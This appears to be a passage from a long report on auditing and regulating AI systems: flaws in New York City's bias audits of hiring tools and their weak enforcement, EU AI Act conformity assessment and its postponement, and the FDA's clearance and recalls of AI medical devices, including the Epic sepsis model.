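Even on the published figures, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is easier to reconcile with the nine low ratios out of 386 given that a full audit produces up to 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race and fourteen for the combinations), and a single low one puts the audit in the 53%. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group had a rate below four fifths of the white rate. The rest showed no clear pattern.

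The auditors did not all calculate the ratio in the same way. The law requires dividing by the highest rate, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained one that did. Auditors evidently disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison, a choice that matters when groups are small. If a tool selects eight of ten applicants from a tiny group and half of everyone else, a few lucky candidates lower every other group's ratio to 0.5 / 0.8, or about 0.63. The rules let auditors exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which prevents such distortions but often leaves Native American and Pacific Islander applicants out of the results.

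The law also lets an employer rely on pooled data from several employers that use the same tool, if it contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. Suppose a small firm's tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.6, while a large firm's selects 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women. Together they have selected 550 of 1,100 men and 530 of 1,100 women, so the small firm can post the pooled ratio of 0.96. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data was in its audit. They also found reports from different employers, including the airline JetBlue and the drug company Pfizer, that seemed to include results from the same analysis.

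An auditor may use test data when there is too little real data, but the department has set no standards for test data. About 16% of the reports used it. In one case, the auditor used a random number generator to make up applicants' scores. Such an audit tests the generator rather than the hiring tool, so it will find no bias as long as the generator has none. Another set of test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

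Auditors knew of many of these problems. *Auditing Work* reports interviews from the second half of 2023 with 16 people who conducted the audits or did related work. Most liked the law's purpose but thought it was a poor way to organise audits. Their main practical difficulty was getting data. The law binds employers, but vendors usually hold the data, and some refused to share it or cited confidentiality agreements. One auditor said the guidance on choosing data was so loose that a dishonest auditor could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Another described a client that had no records of applicants' sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half male.

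The interviewees also disagreed about what independence requires. Some sold clients advice on reducing bias along with the audit, while others thought that auditors should not give advice. American law bars financial auditors from selling many such services to the companies they audit, but Local Law 144 has no similar rule. Some employers had asked another of their own departments to do the audit, although the city's guidance excludes anyone who works for the employer. The advice may have helped. One auditor reported that the audits led clients to document their AI systems properly for the first time, and *Auditing Work* treats this as a modest success.

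### The state audits the city

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints to find violations. This approach was likely to miss most of them, because an applicant who never receives a notice cannot know that software rejected her. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, called the department's system "ineffective" in a report on its enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025.

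The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints process by calling 311, the city's general helpline. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the staff's calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that an operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. The department had received very few complaints and had not tried to find out why.

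The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, concerning the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and how companies had posted the results. Nobody had fully investigated these potential violations. But the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help, so its single finding is hard to trust.

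The choice of companies was a bigger weakness than the review itself. Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled lists of companies that had published an audit, and the department took its 32 from those lists. The department could therefore find companies that had done their audits badly, but not those that had ignored the law.

Timko and Schmidt, who write for a consultancy that sells these audits, give the fullest account of the city's reply. The department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training and records, and stronger reviews with technical help. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully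 investigate the violations the Comptroller had flagged. These refusals undercut its defence, because a department that waits for complaints and does not receive most of them will see no evidence of widespread violations whether or not they exist.

### Enforcement in 2026

Soon afterwards, Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who took office in January 2026, appointed Sam Levine, formerly the head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, to lead the department. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes an early focus on hidden fees and on subscriptions that are hard to cancel, so hiring software was not the first priority. In August, Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, still called enforcement of Local Law 144 quiet but warned employers that this could change quickly.

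By autumn there were signs that the department might enforce Local Law 144 more actively. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine presented an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing the city's existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, says the department now has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. Lack of resources is therefore less of an excuse for weak enforcement than it was. It is unclear whether the department has yet fined anyone under the law. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in 2025, and the Comptroller's staff found that such actions had been rare.

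State law has increased the legal risk to employers of a bad audit result. *New York State and City Employment Law Update January 2026* (Paul, Weiss, 2026) reports that the state's human rights law now explicitly bans employment practices with a disparate impact. Ogletree Deakins, another law firm, points to the risk of keeping a tool after data have shown such an impact. An employer could respond by fixing or dropping a tool with a low impact ratio, or, more cynically, by deciding that its software doesn't "substantially assist" hiring decisions and so needs no audit, which avoids producing the evidence.

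### Audit washing

Critics of the law fear that it encourages audit washing, in which an audit makes biased software look respectable. News outlets reported in 2023 that companies would have to prove their hiring software was free of racist or sexist bias, which the law has never required.

One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version left out the number of applicants in each group. Another audit used only test data and marked every result in green. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards even when data on the sex or race of most applicants was missing, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

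So companies do use the audits to reassure people, but there is less evidence that the audits have misled anyone. Trained students struggled to find the reports, and probably few ordinary applicants have read one. Employers choosing software seem more likely to read the reports, since a vendor can show them the audit. These studies didn't test whether an audit makes employers more willing to buy a biased product.

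Defenders of auditing can argue that New York did not test it fairly. The law's definition of covered software let most employers exempt themselves, and the department enforcing the law hardly checked the rest. One auditor in *Auditing Work* compared the law to a first pancake, which always comes out badly but makes the later ones better.

This explains why there were so few audits, but not why the published ones were so poor. The law permitted most of their faults. An honest auditor who followed every rule would still report 0.9 in the earlier example when the true figure was 0.71, and could still hide a small firm's disparity by pooling its data with other firms' data. Strictly enforcing the present law would therefore produce many more reports of similar quality. The defenders are right that these are faults in the rules rather than in auditing itself. Some are easy to fix. Gerchick and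 colleagues propose that employers submit every audit to a public archive in a standard format, with a version number for the tool, and keep the old reports available.

It is harder to decide whether to add a pass mark. Without one, the law doesn't require employers to respond to what an audit finds. But a pass mark would give employers more reason to choose flattering data, which is already easy to do. The pollution auditors in Gujarat often reported false passes when the plants hired and paid them. New York's employers also choose and pay their auditors, and nobody routinely rechecks the data. Under those conditions, a threshold of 0.8 might mostly lead to reported ratios just above it.

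Other states rely on liability instead. Cunningham and Witt describe an Illinois law, in force since January 2026, that forbids employers to use AI with a discriminatory effect, and a Connecticut law that, from October 2027, will require notice to applicants but no audit. Connecticut will let courts consider an employer's bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim, which gives employers a reason to test thoroughly. In New York, a thorough test mainly creates a risk for the employer that publishes it.

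None of the studies of Local Law 144 described here measured whether hiring became fairer. Wright and colleagues conclude that the law's design makes it impossible for researchers to know whether it has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor. The published ratios don't show whether hiring became fairer even for a single tool. Gerchick and colleagues compared reports from 2023 and 2024 and found that some auditors had reused data from the same period and others had switched to newer data, often without saying whether the software had changed. A proper test would compare whom employers hired before and after July 2023, in New York and in similar cities without the law. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment decision tools affect employees, but Local Law 144 was chiefly meant to protect applicants, including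 those who never became employees because the software rejected them.

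## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

New York makes employers responsible for auditing hiring software, although the vendor often holds the data. The EU's AI Act puts most of the responsibility on the maker, which must complete a conformity assessment before it sells a high-risk system. For hiring software, the maker carries out the assessment itself. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 or later. Nobody can say yet whether they reduce harm, and the closest evidence comes from older European checks on products such as breast implants and toys.

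### How a CV-ranking tool gets to market

Suppose a small company makes software that compares CVs with a job description and shows recruiters the five closest matches. The company first has to work out whether its tool is high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, and point 4(a) covers recruitment. In its worked examples, the European Commission classifies a tool of this kind as high-risk even if recruiters can override its ranking, because the ranking is a primary input to their decision. New York's "substantially assist" test is narrower. The Commission's examples also include software that picks which social media users see a job ad, so Meta's delivery of job ads, for which the American settlement set no targets, would probably count as high-risk in Europe.

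Article 6(3) exempts systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, such as scheduling interviews or sorting CVs into a searchable database. The maker decides whether its tool qualifies, much as employers do in New York. But a maker that claims the exemption must document its reasons and register the tool in an EU database, so a regulator can find the claim and dispute it.

Our company's tool ranks people, so it doesn't qualify. Under Article 9, the company must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, such as the risk that the tool ranks women below equally qualified men. It must then reduce those risks and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Before sale, it must also test the tool against metrics and thresholds set in advance, so that it can't pick the most favourable measure after seeing the results.

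The Act gives no figures for these thresholds. One maker could require an impact ratio of at least 0.9 for women and another only 0.75, so a tool with a ratio of 0.8 would fail the first maker's test and pass the second's. The thresholds have to be "appropriate" to the tool's purpose, and a regulator could argue that 0.75 is not, but it would have to make that argument separately for each tool.

According to *EU AI Act questions and answers*, a guide by the law firm CMS, Article 10 requires the data used to train and test the tool to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. If the tool learned from the past decisions of employers that mostly hired men, the company would have to look for bias in favour of men and correct it.

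To test for ethnic bias, the company needs to know applicants' ethnicity, which European privacy law treats as especially sensitive. The Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias, and the Omnibus extended it to employers and to makers of other AI systems. The company may use such data only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. It may not pass the data on, and it must delete it once it has corrected the bias. The exception removes a legal obstacle that might have stopped careful makers from testing at all, but they may still lack the data. Missing data on race and sex was the most common fault in New York's audits.

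Other articles require an appropriate level of accuracy and security, and a design that lets a person oversee the tool. The company describes all of this in a technical file. Annex IV sets out the file's contents, including how the tool works, where the training data came from, which tests the company ran and the results. Small companies may use a simplified form.

The company then carries out the assessment under *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, which is only a few lines long. It verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its own technical file to judge whether the tool complies, and checks that its development process and monitoring plan match the file. No outsider takes part. A careful company may well discover a missing test or an undocumented data source this way. It is much less likely to discover that its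 idea of "sufficiently representative" was wrong, because the people who check the file work for the company that held that idea.

If the company is satisfied that the tool complies, it signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for that claim. It then adds the CE mark, in digital form for software, and registers the tool in the EU database. The mark on a CV-ranking tool shows employers that the maker claims to have followed the law, but not that anyone else has checked. The public database entry will include the instructions for use, where the maker has to state the tool's accuracy, but not the technical file. It also won't list the private employers that use the tool, who have to tell applicants themselves that they use it.

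After selling the tool, the company must collect data on how it performs and report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as laws against discrimination. National regulators, which the Act calls market surveillance authorities, can demand the technical file, have the tool tested and order its withdrawal. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For a CV-ranking tool, this is the only stage at which an outsider is sure to have the power to inspect it. How often the authorities use that power will matter a great deal, because New York's enforcement department found little by waiting for complaints.

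Under Article 43(4), the company must repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the tool after sale. For a system that keeps learning, changes that the company planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. This exemption is sensible because a tool that learned every week would otherwise need a new assessment every week, but it requires the first assessment to anticipate how the tool may change as it learns.

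### Which systems need an outside check

A notified body is an organisation that an EU country has designated to carry out outside conformity assessments. The division below comes from the European Commission's *Article 43*, an annotated edition of the main provision, and from the Omnibus.

| System | Where the Act lists it | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|---|
| AI for hiring, education, credit, critical infrastructure, policing, migration or courts | Annex III, points 2 to 8 | The maker |
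| Biometric systems, if the maker has fully applied harmonised standards | Annex III, point 1 | The maker or a notified body, as the maker chooses |
| Biometric systems in all other cases | Annex III, point 1 | A notified body |
| AI safety components in products such as medical devices, lifts and toys | Annex I, Section A | Whoever the law on that product requires |
| AI safety components in machinery, cars and aircraft | Annex I, Section B | Whoever the law on that product requires, with most of the AI Act not applying directly |

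Biometric systems here are systems that identify people at a distance, categorise them by their physical traits or infer their emotions. If the police, immigration or asylum authorities will use such a system, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

An outside assessment goes much further than a self-assessment. Under *Annex VII* of the Act, the notified body examines the quality management system and the technical file, and monitors the maker afterwards. It can obtain the training and test data, run its own tests if the maker's are inadequate and, as a last resort, examine the trained model. Guidehouse, the firm that checks Meta's housing ads, has none of this access. However, the maker chooses and pays its notified body, the same arrangement that led Gujarat's pollution auditors to report so many false readings.

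The Act's drafters let the makers of most stand-alone systems do their own assessments because certifiers had little experience outside product safety. They presented this as an initial arrangement, and Article 43(6) allows the Commission to extend outside checks to the other uses in Annex III. This was reasonable in 2024, when few organisations could have examined a hiring algorithm competently, but it means software that can deny people a job, a loan or a university place is checked less rigorously than a lift.

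The Omnibus confirmed that makers do not have to use a notified body just because their product contains a high-risk AI component. If the law on a product lets makers who follow harmonised standards assess it themselves, they can still do so, provided the standards they follow also cover the AI requirements. The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient, unless a failure of the AI would endanger someone.

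### The missing standards

Software is hard to test against terms like "sufficiently representative" and "appropriate". The EU usually addresses this with harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal has listed a standard, regulators must presume that a maker who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers (the "presumption of conformity"). Following the standard is voluntary, but a maker who doesn't must show compliance by other means.

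A standard could turn the vague duty on data into a list of checks, and passing them would give our company some protection if a regulator later objected. Standards matter more to a biometrics company, which can assess its own system only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or, where the Commission has issued them, equivalent specifications. Until either exists, it needs a notified body to do the assessment.

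The standards are very late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest. That standard covers how a maker organises its work, but it can't determine how accurate or fair the resulting tool has to be.

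Some of the delay may come from the subject. Engineers can agree on how much current a kettle may leak because they can measure the current and know how it affects people. But how much a hiring tool's results may differ between men and women is partly a political question, and a standards committee has no obvious mandate to answer it. The committee might well avoid the question by standardising how makers document the gap and letting each set its own limit. The presumption of conformity would then protect a maker whose tool showed a large gap, provided the maker had documented it as the standard required.

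Notified bodies were also late. A country needs an authority to designate them, and *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most member states were behind schedule a week before the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* described the same problem for the bodies that check medical devices. In July 2026 the EU was still citing delays in setting up these authorities as a reason for postponing the duties for high-risk systems.

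The Omnibus is meant to speed up designation. A body that already checks products under other EU laws can use a single application where those laws provide for one, and it may provisionally assess the AI in those products if it has shown certain competences. It must apply for full designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The duties for AI in products start six months later, so slow designation could still leave makers without a body to assess their products.

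### The postponement and its critics

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for stand-alone systems were due to apply. The amended Article 113 delays the duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the uses in Annex III, and by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, for AI built into the products in Annex I.

The European Union justified the delay mainly by the missing standards and authorities, which would have made compliance much more expensive than planned. A company that designed its tests in 2026 might have had to redo them when a standard appeared. The Commission had originally proposed to start the duties once the standards were ready, and no later than the present dates. Some governments wanted more certainty, and Ireland asked for fixed dates in the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a collection of member states' comments. The final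 law has fixed dates. The European Parliament also gave preventing legal uncertainty as its reason in *AI Act* (2026), a press release on the final vote, in which it approved the law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

One group of critics thinks the change does too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments are "more cosmetic than real". In her view, the EU has gained time without fixing the law. She is right that a small maker of hiring software will have to do nearly the same work in December 2027 as it would have in August 2026, apart from some simpler paperwork.

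Civil liberties groups, including European Digital Rights, objected for the opposite reason. They saw the Commission's digital simplification plans as a retreat from protections the EU had only just adopted. In the meantime, people rejected by a biased tool have to rely on older discrimination and privacy law, which gives them no right to be assessed with a tested tool.

The case for delay is stronger for face recognition than for hiring software. A face recognition company could have been legally required to use a notified body when no country had designated one. The maker of a CV-ranking tool needs no notified body, and the standards are optional for it. Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, an article by auditors, uses a fictional loan-scoring app to argue that missing standards needn't stop anyone from examining a high-risk system now. Auditors have an interest in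 that conclusion, but Relman Colfax did examine Upstart's real lending model without a European standard. The better argument for delaying the rules on hiring software is that several countries had no regulator ready to enforce them, so nobody there would have checked the declarations that makers signed.

A less visible rule, Article 111(2), may matter more than the 16-month delay. It exempts any system that was on the market before the high-risk duties start to apply, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers the type and model, not just the copies already sold, so if our company sells its first copy in November 2027, it can still sell the same version in 2032 without ever doing a conformity assessment. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring the systems they use into compliance, but private employers have no deadline.

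Each month of delay therefore exempts more systems, and makers have a reason to launch before December 2027. How much this matters depends on what counts as a significant change in design. Makers update AI products often, so few exemptions will last long if regulators count a new underlying model as such a change. A narrower definition would let old tools stay exempt for years and reward makers for not improving them.

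### The PIP breast implants

The best-known failure of a notified body involved much simpler technology. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold silicone breast implants with a CE mark. European law required an outside assessment, and PIP used TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing firm. TÜV Rheinland examined the design file, which specified an approved medical silicone, and inspected the quality system. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, and all the visits were announced in advance. It never inspected the company's business records or had an implant examined.

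Most of the implants contained a cheaper gel that PIP made from industrial silicone. The founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later admitted to police that staff had hidden the evidence before inspections. Surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures, and in March 2010 the French regulator inspected the factory and found the unapproved gel. By then around 300,000 women worldwide had PIP implants. A British expert review in 2012 concluded that the implants were two to six times as likely to rupture as other brands, but found no evidence that the gel was toxic. A French court sentenced Mas to four years in prison for fraud.

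The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that the law placed no general duty on a notified body to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records. It had to act only if it had evidence that something was wrong. A notified body could therefore follow the procedure for ten years without finding out what was in the product. Invoices might have revealed the fraud, since a company that buys too little approved silicone for the implants it sells must be filling them with something else. A Paris appeal court nonetheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

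The EU later tightened its medical device rules, which now require notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. Annex VII of the AI Act provides for periodic audits and allows the notified body to run additional tests, but it does not require unannounced visits. A dishonest AI company would also have less physical evidence to hide than PIP, which had barrels of silicone in its factory. The AI company could submit one version of its model for assessment and sell another.

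Software is easier to check, though, because outsiders can test it without visiting the maker's premises. A regulator could buy access to a CV-ranking tool under another name and send it matched applications, much as Buolamwini and Gebru sent photographs to face classifiers. It could then compare the results with the technical file. This would be cheaper than cutting open implants, and the maker would have no warning.

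PIP's fraud came to light because surgeons noticed and reported ruptured implants. Bias in a hiring tool leaves no comparable physical sign, and even the employer never learns how well the rejected candidates would have done the job. If makers of hiring software report few incidents after 2027, that will be weak evidence that their tools are fair.

### The wider record of CE checks

One scandal can't show how well a whole system works, and comparing injuries with and without CE checks is hard because a product that needs the mark can't legally be sold in Europe without it. Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues made a related comparison in the *BMJ* in 2016, following 309 new heart, bone and nerve devices that received a CE mark between 2005 and 2010. In Europe, a notified body had to be satisfied that a device was safe and performed as intended. For the riskiest devices, the US regulator usually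 also required proof that they benefited patients, which took longer.

Safety alerts or recalls later affected 27% of the devices that reached the European market first, compared with 14% of those approved first in the United States. After adjustment for differences between the devices, the estimated rate was 2.9 times as high for the devices that reached Europe first (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2). Makers may have launched their more experimental devices in Europe, and an alert or recall doesn't mean that anyone was injured. The result is consistent with the idea that a demanding outside check keeps some bad products off the market, but it doesn't show whether the European check was better than none.

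This finding applies only partly to AI. European-style notified bodies will assess biometric systems, so the finding is a reason to ask how much evidence those bodies will require. It has little bearing on hiring or credit software, which no outside body will assess before sale.

For these systems, the accuracy of makers' own declarations is more relevant. Makers of toys and electronics mostly assess their own products. When the Commission proposed stricter product inspections in 2017, it reported that 32% of the toys and 58% of the electronics that authorities had inspected did not meet EU requirements on safety or consumer information. These figures overstate the problem, because inspectors look for suspicious products and some of the faults were only in the labelling. But all of these products should have met the requirements before going on sale, and for most of them the maker had signed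 a declaration that they did.

AI declarations could turn out better or worse than those for toys. A company that sells hiring software to large employers has a reputation to protect, unlike an anonymous toy seller on an online marketplace, and its customers may ask to see the technical file. But the maker of a CV-ranking tool has to decide for itself what the requirement is before declaring that the tool meets it, whereas a toymaker can look up how much lead its paint may contain. Even an honest maker could easily misjudge the requirement.

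Before the Commission extends outside checks to hiring, credit and the other self-assessed uses, Article 43(6) requires it to consider how effectively self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity to do more. Incident reports won't show how well self-assessment prevents harm if people don't know they have been harmed. Regulators could get better evidence by testing a random sample of registered tools against their makers' declarations, much like the rechecks of pollution readings in Gujarat. They could draw the sample from the EU database, although it will leave out the older tools that Article 111(2) exempts.

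## Approval and recall of AI medical devices

Researchers cannot yet study the results of the EU's rules for high-risk AI, but they have decades of results from medical AI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised its first AI devices, two programs that screened for cervical cancer, in 1995, and now lists more than 1,300 products. The FDA checks most of them before sale, and public databases record many of the injuries, malfunctions and recalls that follow. Researchers can therefore see some of what the checks missed, but it is much harder to tell how much harm the checks prevented.

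### The routes to market

Nearly all AI devices reach American hospitals through a procedure called 510(k) clearance, named after a section of US law. The maker has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market (the predicate). The two must have the same purpose, and any technical differences must not make the new device less safe or effective. For example, a company whose software marks suspected tumours on chest scans might run it on stored scans with known diagnoses and compare the results with the predicate's. The company doesn't have to test the software on new patients or find out whether it improved anyone's treatment.

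A new kind of device has no predicate, but its maker can use the De Novo route if the risk is low or moderate. This route requires evidence that the device is safe and effective in its own right. Later products can cite the device as their predicate. The strictest route, premarket approval, is for the riskiest devices, such as many implants, and usually requires clinical trials.

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* argues that clearance by similarity is weak because gaps in the evidence can pass from one device to the next. If the first tumour detector in a chain finds 90% of tumours, and the FDA accepts each new one as equivalent to its predicate despite a detection rate two percentage points lower, the sixth will find only 80%. Newer software may well be better than its predecessor, but the procedure doesn't guarantee it. According to the paper's title,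 only three of the 1,357 cleared devices were properly tested for whether patients did better.

Software also changes after sale. A maker generally needs a new submission for a significant change, which would be slow for a product it retrains often. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) explains how a maker can instead describe future changes in its first application and have the FDA authorise them in advance. The maker of the tumour detector might plan to retrain it on images from a new brand of scanner, and specify the test data and the accuracy the new version must reach. It could then release any version that passed. The EU's AI Act treats planned changes in much the same way.

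Some medical software needs no clearance. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026) gives the example of a program that estimates a patient's risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The agency does not intend to regulate it if a doctor can review the reasons for its estimate. If the same program predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours, the agency does regulate it, because a doctor in a hurry is more likely to follow the program unthinkingly. The FDA's commissioner presented the guidance as a cut in unnecessary regulation, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes the change as modest.

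### Which devices makers recalled

In the United States, a recall can mean removing a product from use or correcting it where it is, for example with a software update. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 FDA-cleared AI devices to the agency's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of the devices (6.3%). Wrong diagnoses or measurements accounted for 109 of the recalls, and delayed or lost functions for 44.

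Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about double the share for all 510(k) devices. Early recalls were still uncommon, and 96.6% of the devices had none in their first year. Some of the difference from other 510(k) devices may arise because many of the AI devices were new. A product cleared in 2023 could not have had a late recall by November 2024, so a sample with many recent products will skew toward early recalls.

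Lee and colleagues also found that devices whose public FDA summaries reported no clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall of other devices (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of recall of those from private companies (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 14.6). Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls.

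The researchers suggest that investors may press public companies to launch too early. Another explanation is that large companies sell more units, so more users can find faults, and have more staff to process complaints. They may also sell more scanners and monitors with built-in AI, which can be recalled because of a problem with a cable or battery. The researchers adjusted for medical specialty and year of clearance, but not for sales or whether the product included hardware.

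AI medical devices that include hardware seem more likely to be recalled than software alone. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices authorised up to August 2024. Makers had recalled 43 of them. The recall rate was 12.1% for products that combined software with a physical device and 2.1% for software alone. Half of the recalls came within 458 days of authorisation.

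Their evidence on clinical validation is weaker than it looks from the raw recall rates. Makers recalled 2.6% of the devices with a clinical performance study, 7.8% of those without one, and 7.2% of those whose documents didn't say. After adjustment for other characteristics, the estimated recall rate for devices whose documents didn't say was only 1.39 times that of devices with a study, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference. The statistical method pulls uncertain effects towards zero, which is prudent with just 43 recalls and more than 30 characteristics to consider, but could hide a real effect. Together, the two studies make it plausible that validated devices fail less often. But as with workplace safety certificates, the reason may be that more careful makers are more likely to run studies.

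The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the numbers from Lee and colleagues. There is also some reason for caution because the studies counted 60 and 43 recalled devices from lists that largely overlap. The slightly different periods they covered may partly explain the gap, but matching product names to recall notices probably also involves judgement.

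### Reports of injuries and malfunctions

Device makers must report certain injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, and doctors and patients may do so. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by Tuoi Tre News, found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices. Only 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming.

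The most serious reports concerned TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In TruDi's first three years or so on the market, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. After the maker added machine learning in 2021, the agency received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, and at least ten people were injured, according to the reports. Two patients who had strokes are suing. TruDi's current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the AI to any injury.

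The reports can't show whether the change caused the increase. They don't include the number of operations that used TruDi before and after the change, so the increase could reflect higher sales. Lawsuits and publicity can also prompt people to report. And a report may be mistaken. Medtronic reviewed 16 claims that its AI heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms and concluded that only one was right, though the company was judging its own product.

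Under-reporting is probably the larger problem. Ren and colleagues searched the FDA's database of adverse events and the safety notices of 18 European countries, and found no matching report or notice for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Some matches may have failed because product names differed, but a regulator who relied only on these sources would have had no warning about half of the devices that makers later recalled. A missed tumour, like bias in a hiring tool, can easily go unreported because nobody notices it.

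### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis occurs when the body's reaction to an infection damages its organs, and about a third of patients who die in American hospitals have it. Early treatment saves lives, but early sepsis looks like many other conditions. In 2018 Epic Systems, the leading American supplier of electronic patient records, released a model that uses a patient's record to calculate their risk of sepsis and alerts staff when it is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model had not gone through FDA clearance, so hospitals depended on Epic's figures for its accuracy unless they tested it themselves.

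Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. University of Michigan researchers tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021).

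NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, reports that sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays and that the model missed 1,709 of them (67%), even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays, about 6,900. It caught the other 843 cases, so only about 12% of its alerts (843 / 6,900) were right.

The two AUCs differ mainly because the two sides defined sepsis differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains in Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so an alert could count as correct even if the patient's doctor had already started treatment and the alert was no use. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. Singh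 added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it used a definition that matters less to patients.

Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to their hospital, as customers are supposed to do before using it (Tech Brew, 2021). The company could also point to a randomised trial in an emergency department at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, where patients received antibiotics sooner if staff saw the alerts. Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* gives the company's account of the trial. The result is a good reason not to judge an alert by its AUC alone, since a mediocre prediction can still prompt busy staff to look at a patient again. But the trial took place in one department, which also involved its pharmacists, so the result may not hold in hospitals that only switched the alerts on.

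Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different type of model, trained on each hospital's own patients, and adopts an international definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that work on the new version began in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, so the study's publication can't have prompted it.

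Independent researchers have now tested the second version at several large hospital systems. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran both versions on the same patients at four of them. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version at a fifth without showing doctors the scores, so that the scores could not influence their decisions.

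| Test | Version | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
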